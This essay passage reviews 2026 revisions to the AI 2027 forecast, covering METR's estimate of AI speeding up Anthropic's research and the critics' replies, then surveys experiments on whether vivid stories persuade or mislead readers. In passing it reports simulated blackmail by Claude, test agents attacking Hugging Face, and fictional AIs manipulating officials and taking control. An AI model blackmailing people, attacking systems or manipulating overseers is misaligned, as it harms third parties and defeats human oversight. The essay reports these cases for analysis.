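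METR used its right to say what kind of evidence was missing. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, said the redactions included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on this project or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, added that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The AI 2027 team's next forecast needed both the benchmark trend, which outsiders can debate, and the 80% figure, which they have to take on trust.

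### From a doubled pace to five months ahead

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the team's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on November 10. They calculated that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A rough version of the calculation starts with a pace of 1.9, which is 0.9 above the old rate. Adding 80% of that increase, 0.72, to the old rate of 1 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. METR's uncertainty carries over, so the same calculation gives 1.24 if the true pace is 1.3 and 2.6 if it is 3.

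The team then looked for the point in AI 2027 at which AI speeds up progress by the same amount, and concluded that the real world was five months ahead of the story. The size of this lead depends on how the overall speed-up is converted into a speed-up in algorithmic progress. If algorithms supply half of all progress, as AI 2027 assumes, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithmic progress to be 2.4 times as fast. In the story, Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and Agent-2 makes it 3 times as fast in January 2027, so the story passes 2.4 by that January at the latest. On this rougher calculation, the lead is at most two months.

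Even a two-month lead would be a large reversal, because AI's contribution to AI research was the scenario's worst result in the February grading, at 17% of the predicted pace.

Cotra explained why a speed-up of 1.7 implies a much larger effect on researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so she estimated that they would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing power stays on its old path, improving algorithms three times as fast takes nine times (3²) as much labor.

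She raised her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that internal models made them about 12 times faster, which is close to her figure but has the same weaknesses as other self-reports. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

The acceleration had been unlikely under the team's own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The team tried several methods of forecasting a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) from the new evidence.

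| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep improving itself without more chips | During 2027 |
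| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters then concluded that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The agreement among the methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because several of them rely on recent data from Anthropic and could all be wrong for the same reason. The last method is also odd because it keeps only the few simulations that were fast enough. This makes sense if the model is sound and what happened was one of its unlikely outcomes, but such a bad miss may mean that the model itself is wrong. The team considered several explanations and reached no firm conclusion.

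Alternatively, the model may have been closer to the truth than METR was. When a forecast gives an event a 4% chance and a noisy estimate then indicates that it happened, part of the right response is to doubt the estimate. METR's lower figures would have been much more likely under the model.

### What points the other way

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

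This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because AI may be helping one company more than another. But this difference, and the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers, make it doubtful that Anthropic is typical of the industry. DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In late November, The News International reported on an interview in which the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

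Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare forecasts with real research work. At an 80% success rate, AI 2027 projected tasks more than 110 times as long as those that AI could complete inside either company. His link for the forecast leads to the graph on the scenario's website, and Lifland had already admitted that its curve illustrated the model poorly. But Naam also tested a more careful extrapolation based on ECI scores, and its task lengths were still 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so AI could be improving twice as fast on those and more slowly on messy ones.

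Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's conclusions but later reconsidered. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that faster growth in computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but companies also use chips to test ideas.

His other argument matters more for AI 2027. METR studied whether AI can automate AI research, but most people who expect superintelligence to take decades doubt the step after that. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which will take time to collect, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Greenblatt and Newman had reached the same point in 2025, when they realized how much depended on the breadth of a superhuman researcher's skills.

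In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) saw strong evidence that AI would automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to produce a larger one even with a fixed number of chips, and a year of faster progress with a growing supply of chips doesn't establish that.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually expects fast progress, thought the team had gone slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thought much of the evidence wasn't new. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

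The longest timelines came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when the panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone is much broader than an SAR and closer to TED-AI, so the panel's forecasts could be consistent with the AI 2027 team's forecasts for automated research, but they are hard to reconcile with what the team expects to follow it.

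The panel answered before METR's report, and similar groups have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to expect the milestone before the panel's dates, but 18 months of benchmark results aren't enough to tell whether those dates are five years too late or twenty.

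### Plan A: a recommendation in story form

Between the April and August updates, the team published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which they described as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction" (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries develop AI slowly and are transparent about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios, so that outsiders can check their work.

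Plan A's label states its purpose, which answers part of Bender's complaint about disguised fiction. AI 2027 had said it was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but its critics suspected it was both. Plan A also requires readers to believe less about what will happen, because a plan only has to be achievable and better than the alternatives. Its authors considered it plausible enough to aim for.

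Critics therefore had to attack the politics instead of the dates. Axios pointed to a gridlocked Congress, tension with China and an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo replied that it is worth recommending the right policy even to people who probably won't listen. That is a fair reason to make the recommendation, but it weakens the claim that the plan is plausible.

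One reader of the announcement admired the detail but thought the scenario did not state its political assumptions. He wrote that by 2028 its leaders seem to have accepted the AI safety community's view that AI policy and China policy are inseparable, while most real politicians treat them as separate subjects. He also thought it had left out the most tempting option for a politician, taking over the AI companies. He argued that voters dislike the companies, the government has the legal powers, and the simplest promise often wins an election. AI 2027 had included a similar step in its slowdown ending, where the president uses emergency powers to merge the trailing companies into OpenBrain.

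The team's own forecasts soon caused a bigger problem for Plan A. The plan assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Four months later, the team put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If that is right, governments that become convinced in 2028 may be too late to follow the plan.

The separation between forecasting and recommending didn't last either. The November update follows its new dates immediately with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. People who want a pause have a reason to prefer early dates, so readers should check the calculations carefully. But these forecasters spent most of 2025 moving their dates later, when early dates would have helped their case just as much.

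### What skeptics said in 2026

In September, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, responded to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He calls the idea that AI will work out the missing steps by improving itself a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

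METR's report, which came out two months later, weakens the last part of this argument, because the idea's age doesn't matter much if someone can measure AI speeding up AI research, even with a wide margin of error. But Newport's first point still holds, because faster research doesn't prove that superintelligence is within reach. One of his readers answered that models had scored at most 2% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Another reader replied that such tests measure knowledge in a well-contained setting.

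Newport's second claim is that companies become careless about ordinary harm when they believe they are in a race that will decide humanity's fate. This could be true whether or not superintelligence is possible. His example is an incident in the summer of 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He blames OpenAI for removing restrictions and running the agents in a poorly secured environment to get a high score on a hacking test. AI 2027 describes much the same pressure on OpenBrain, though Newport disagrees with it about where the race leads.

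Bender and Hanna (2026) remained as critical as before. On May 4, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, they reviewed a panel on extinction risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. They were disappointed that a politician with a long record on labor mentioned jobs and datacenters only in passing. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, said that people who discuss nuclear weapons never treat the bombs as making the decisions. In her view, talk of superintelligence treats an imagined machine that way, which lets the people who build, sell and profit from AI avoid responsibility. Hanna added that what matters is who connects these systems to critical infrastructure and gives them control.

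This is a useful test for any scenario, and AI 2027 does better on it than the panel did. Its disaster depends on a series of human decisions, including how OpenBrain trains its models and how ten people vote. Responsibility becomes harder to assign only after Agent-5 starts manipulating officials.

Bender also doubted the comparison between AI treaties and nuclear treaties, because governments would be making promises about private companies instead of their own weapons. Her objection also applies to Plan A, but it is not decisive, since governments have made such promises before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to control what companies and private citizens do on their territory. Still, inspectors would have to verify what happens inside many datacenters. The AI 2027 team had recognized this difficulty when it added a crash program for verification to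 its earlier pause scenario.

Narayanan's note about automation at Anthropic is relevant to one of the team's November methods, which extrapolates the share of research tasks that AI has automated until it reaches 100%. He argues that automating tasks doesn't automate the process that connects them. If he is right, that share could reach 100% without producing a superhuman researcher.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

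Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the new forecasts with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode released on November 27. Patel had expected a debate but found that his guests agreed on more than he had thought (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Their main disagreement was about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil accepted that such a feedback loop could produce ten years of progress in six months, but he gave it only a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thought the evidence was too weak for more. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected limits such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly after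 that.

Tadepalli and Davidson raised the same question, and METR's evidence bears on it only indirectly. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, so he and Kokotajlo disagree widely about the next decade. For 2027, Erdil predicted AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence.

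They nevertheless agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% matters less than it seems, because even a one-in-five chance of such a transformation is reason enough for a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it might need a treaty. Erdil still thought it was too early for a pause. Kokotajlo corrected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead within a few years, saying instead that misaligned AIs would probably be in charge by then unless companies slowed down substantially.

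### Can the forecast fail?

Krishnan had complained in 2025 that the timelines kept getting longer, and a year later they were getting shorter. The team published its numbers each time, gave reasons that others could check, and admitted in November that its best model had missed badly. A forecast that changes whenever the evidence does can look impossible to refute, but a team protecting a fixed conclusion would have had little reason to announce later dates in 2025.

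The pattern of revisions is weak evidence that the team reacts slowly. Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, seven revisions would have changed direction at most once about 11% of the time. The pattern also fits Mowshowitz's complaint that many people had waited for METR to tell them what the companies were already saying.

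The November forecast can be proved wrong, but the test will be less clear-cut than its dates suggest. The forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause would leave it untested. An SAR would also exist first inside a company, and outsiders may have to rely on another partly redacted report to learn about it.

Even a clear result wouldn't settle the argument between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance, and Erdil 20%, that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. If it does, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome only 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did, and Kokotajlo could reasonably say he had never been sure.

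The team has changed its dates much more than its story. Through every revision, it has expected automated research to lead quickly to superintelligence, and companies to be unprepared to control it. The first expectation is still untested, because no company has fully automated its research yet. If one does and progress then speeds up only slightly, the team will have to give up the central idea of AI 2027, whichever year that happens.

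## What experiments show about stories, vividness and belief

Roose expected critics of AI 2027 to say that such stories frighten people more than they educate them. Researchers can test whether a story frightens people by questioning them before and after they read it. Testing whether it educates them is harder, because researchers have to compare readers' beliefs with what later happens. Most of the relevant experiments have measured only persuasion.

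No published experiment appears to have tested AI 2027 itself, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of shorter texts about AI and other risks, and from older research on forecasters.

### Reading about the dangers of AI

The closest test used *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's predecessor to AI 2027. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each one of four short readings: Aschenbrenner's text, a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or, as a baseline, a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated," before and after reading.

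Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews, with some seeing AI as a tool people can control and others as an agent they may be unable to control. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Groups that small give a study an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) That would be a huge effect for a reading of less than five minutes, so the study can't show that Aschenbrenner's text had no effect. About 90% of the people Field invited did not take part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety.

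The general public may be easier to persuade. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans with no background in computer science read excerpts from three published articles about the dangers of AI. One article described simulations in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterward, the 97 participants included in the analysis thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control, the central danger in AI 2027. The study had no comparison group for these readers, and it asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which may explain some of their loss of faith in it.

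The study's main experiment is relevant to Bender's complaint about psychological words. Another 718 people read neutral descriptions of AI, which either stated that nobody understands how models "think" or referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on nearly all of their opinions. This suggests that AI 2027 would frighten people about as much if it described Agent-4 in drier language, though a few verbs in an explanatory article humanize AI much less than a character with secret plans does.

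### Arguments with and without an answer

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts polled the American public about arguments for AI risk. These were plain arguments in a few steps, such as the one about "competent non-aligned agents" in its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, and estimated the chance again.

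AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that, in a surprising first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. The pollsters think this happened because they had listed counterarguments under each argument. In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The average rose by about 1.3%.

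The two rounds used different people, and the first was tiny, so this is only a hint that counterarguments matter. If they do, it matters that AI 2027 puts many of its doubts in footnotes and supplements, because someone who reads only the story gets something closer to the one-sided version.

The poll also shows how hard such answers are to interpret. As a control, AI Impacts presented the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production as if it were an argument that AI threatens humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that it is a good argument about music and people rated it as one. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, probably because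 it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction and many participants had started with a higher number.

People's estimates of AI risk can rise even when they hear counterarguments. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections he had collected from colleagues and others. In Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterward. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven wide ranges and the median moved up by one range.

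| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is plausible, since newcomers have more to learn from an hour's discussion, but the 20% in the last row represents only two people. Everyone had chosen to attend an event about whether AI will kill them, and the results leave out about half the audience. The study had no comparison group. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who co-wrote the study.

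### Individual victims and near dates

Charities often tell the story of one victim because they expect it to move people more than statistics do. Researchers tested whether this holds for AI risks in a study of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia. Each read one story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, while others gave statistics on the size of the problem. Every story raised concern, but those about individuals raised it significantly more. Participants also found them more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference in concern.

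The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others drew on real news reports. So a story about AI doesn't have to be true to affect people. But the experiment compared two kinds of short story, and neither is directly comparable to AI 2027, which focuses on companies, governments and AIs and names no victims.

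Research on charity suggests that such concern may not lead to action. *The elusive power of the individual victim* did not find that appeals about one victim work better than appeals about many. It also cites experiments in which stories about individuals produced less support for helpful policies than statistics did. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a victim made people more emotional but mostly didn't make them more willing to donate.

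The date in AI 2027's title might make its danger feel closer. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates in an experiment summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast.

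Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the results for all three forecasts, they found that reading one made people somewhat more worried about unemployment but did not change their policy views. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable. That isn't good evidence that the 2060 forecast raises worry more than the 2026 one, since two similar results can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

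The experiment used short passages about jobs, and people may react differently to a long story about extinction. Still, its results are evidence against the idea that an early date alone makes people demand action.

### Stories about the reader's own life

The largest effects came from a system that helps people write stories about themselves. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people about their lives and used the answers to start a story in which a policy failure affects them. Each participant then continued the story for six or seven minutes, with an AI suggesting the next few words whenever they paused.

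They ran two preregistered experiments, one with 1,007 people about cuts to science funding and one with 894 about a cyberattack on satellites. In each, a second group read a fixed story on the same subject, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. "Closeness" is how relevant and easy to imagine people found the problem. The last column is the second column of results minus the first, which estimates the effect of the fixed story.

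| Outcome | Own story compared with fixed story | Own story compared with unrelated writing | Fixed story compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Closeness, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) | −0.06 |
| Policy attitudes, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The last column is the most relevant to AI 2027 because every reader of AI 2027 gets the same story. Of the stories in these studies, the fixed one in the satellite experiment is also the most like a scenario forecast, because it came from a NATO workshop and described how a hypothetical attack would disrupt everyday life. It made the problem feel about half a standard deviation closer, but the change in policy attitudes was too small to distinguish from zero in groups of about 300. A reader of AI 2027 could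 likewise find the danger much easier to imagine without changing their mind about what governments should do.

People also changed their views on satellites much more than on science funding, perhaps because few of them already had an opinion about satellite security. If so, AI 2027 may have had more influence on readers who were new to the subject than on Marcus or Bender. The table on the Harvard event is consistent with this.

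Detail had mixed effects. In the science funding stories, participants had to wait 14 months to see a specialist. This was the second most common reason people gave both for the story working and for it failing. Some thought so long a wait was unrealistic. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". AI 2027 runs the same risk whenever it gives a month or a number. A reader who finds a superhuman coder in March 2027 absurd may stop taking the rest seriously.

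Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the task, so their study doesn't show how long the effects last. They also acknowledge that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel personal.

### Why greater concern can be a mistake

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and a story adds six points to everyone's estimate. A reader who started at 2% moves to 8%, closer to the truth, while one who started at 50% moves to 56%, further from it. Measuring how much a story raises concern therefore can't show whether it made readers' estimates more accurate.

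The Harvard results don't show whether the event made the audience's estimates more accurate. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to a similar question. If they were right, the event made an already overworried audience less accurate, but if Soares is right, it made them more accurate. Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, though people can also become more confident in a mistaken belief.

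A small pilot experiment shows how a story can change estimates without providing evidence. About half of 42 people recruited through a LessWrong channel imagined being president while China prepared to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. Their estimates of the chances that the US and China would cooperate on AI in various ways over the next century were then 5 to 9 points higher than the other participants'. The crisis was invented, so they learned nothing new about either government from it. It may have reminded them of good reasons for cooperation, or just made cooperation easier to imagine. With so few people, the difference could also be partly luck.

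Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction don't reduce concern about immediate harms, but their finding also doesn't show how much concern either danger deserves.

### Forecasters and the Soviet invasion of Poland

The best-known evidence that detail can mislead forecasters comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983). *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* studied the rule that the chance of two events both happening can't be higher than the chance of either one happening. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

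The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion was one of many ways the suspension could happen, so the two together should have seemed less likely than the suspension alone, but forecasters rated them more than three times as likely. The suspension was easier to believe when the invasion gave it a cause. AI 2027 also links its events by cause, with stolen weights leading to a race and the race to a vote to keep using Agent-4. Marcus made a crude attempt to correct for this effect by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

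Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in bets, which suggests that people aren't just misunderstanding the word "probability". *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with a die that had mostly green faces. Participants would win $25 if their chosen sequence of colors came up. About 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does. The longer sequence had more green, so it looked more typical of the die.

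The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. When people are asked how many of 100 people fit two descriptions, for example, they can more easily see that the number can't exceed how many fit one of them. Forecasters could apply this by asking in how many of 100 possible futures AI automates its own research by 2028. But this would probably help less when each person sees only one version of the event, as in the study of forecasters. Most readers of AI 2027 also see only one version, the detailed one.

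The forecasters' answers also don't show which group was wrong. Those who saw only the suspension may have judged it too unlikely because they didn't think of a plausible cause, which the longer version supplied. Carpenter and colleagues hope their catastrophe stories will help readers in the same way. Neither the invasion nor the suspension happened in 1983, but both groups had thought them very unlikely, so the outcome is little evidence for either group's estimate.

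### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock tested scenarios more directly in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts to judge the chances of several possible futures, then to imagine in more detail how each could come about. Afterward, they raised their probabilities for so many of the futures that the total exceeded 100%, even though only one of the futures could happen.

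For example, an expert might first give four outcomes chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. After imagining a detailed route to each, the expert might give them 45%, 40%, 35% and 25%, for a total of 145%. Each number seems reasonable by itself, and the mistake shows up only when someone adds them. Someone who reads only one scenario has no other estimates to add, so they can't check for this mistake.

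The exercises did the most damage to the experts who were usually better forecasters. Tetlock called these experts foxes because they drew on many ideas, and called those who relied on one big idea hedgehogs. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% as much as they should have, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Foxes' openness helped them learn from what happened, but it also made them too receptive to imaginary events.

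Experts also used excuses to avoid learning from their mistakes. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists the excuses that they had been "off on timing", that the event had almost happened, and that they had been unlucky. Someone who publishes a dated scenario could easily use the first, though the AI 2027 team's grading of its own predictions makes that excuse easier to check.

Later work suggests that scenario thinking can be harmless, or even useful, if people follow some rules. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015 and trained some volunteers for less than an hour a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training taught volunteers to make their probabilities add up to 100%, question their assumptions, and consider the best and worst cases. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes the project as a rare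 example of training that overcomes people's biases and improves their judgment.

This is consistent with Tetlock's earlier result, because the training included the addition that his experts had failed to do. But it doesn't show that the scenarios themselves helped. The volunteers worked out their own scenarios for questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, which is different from reading someone else's story about superintelligence. If anything, the training would have been more useful for writing AI 2027 than for reading it.

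### How to test a story against a memo

Researchers could test what the story adds by presenting the same forecast in two forms. One group would read a part of AI 2027 covering the next year or so. Another would read a memo of the same length, with the same events, dates, reasons and stated uncertainties but no scenes or plot. A third would read something unrelated. Everyone would then estimate the probability of several events, some from the forecast and some not, and would do so again a few months later to show whether any effects lasted.

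A year later, researchers could score the answers. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the story raises a reader's forecast from 30% to 60%. The reader's score improves from 0.49 to 0.16 if the event happens and worsens from 0.09 to 0.36 if it doesn't.

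A single scenario wouldn't be enough, because its readers would look wise if it happened to be right. Researchers would need many forecasts by people who disagree, including some who expect slow progress, and would have to present each as both a story and a memo. If stories educate people, readers should move further toward forecasts that turn out right than toward those that turn out wrong, and the gap should be larger for stories than for memos. If stories only persuade, readers will move toward right and wrong forecasts about equally.

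The groups would have to be large. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for about 300 people per group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.1, which might be realistic for a difference in style alone, researchers would need nearly 1,600 per group.

They would also have to word the questions identically for everyone. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* mentions an earlier survey in which different wording changed people's estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. By comparison, the change in the AI Impacts poll was only 1.3%.

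The experiment could also repeat the test about Poland. Half of each group would estimate the chance that a leading AI company's model weights will be stolen within a year, and the other half the chance that Chinese spies will steal them with an insider's help. If readers of the story rated the detailed theft more likely than the simple one, and readers of the memo did not, the story would have made its readers' beliefs less consistent. Nobody could score estimates of human extinction in the same way, because nobody would be alive to score them if it happened.
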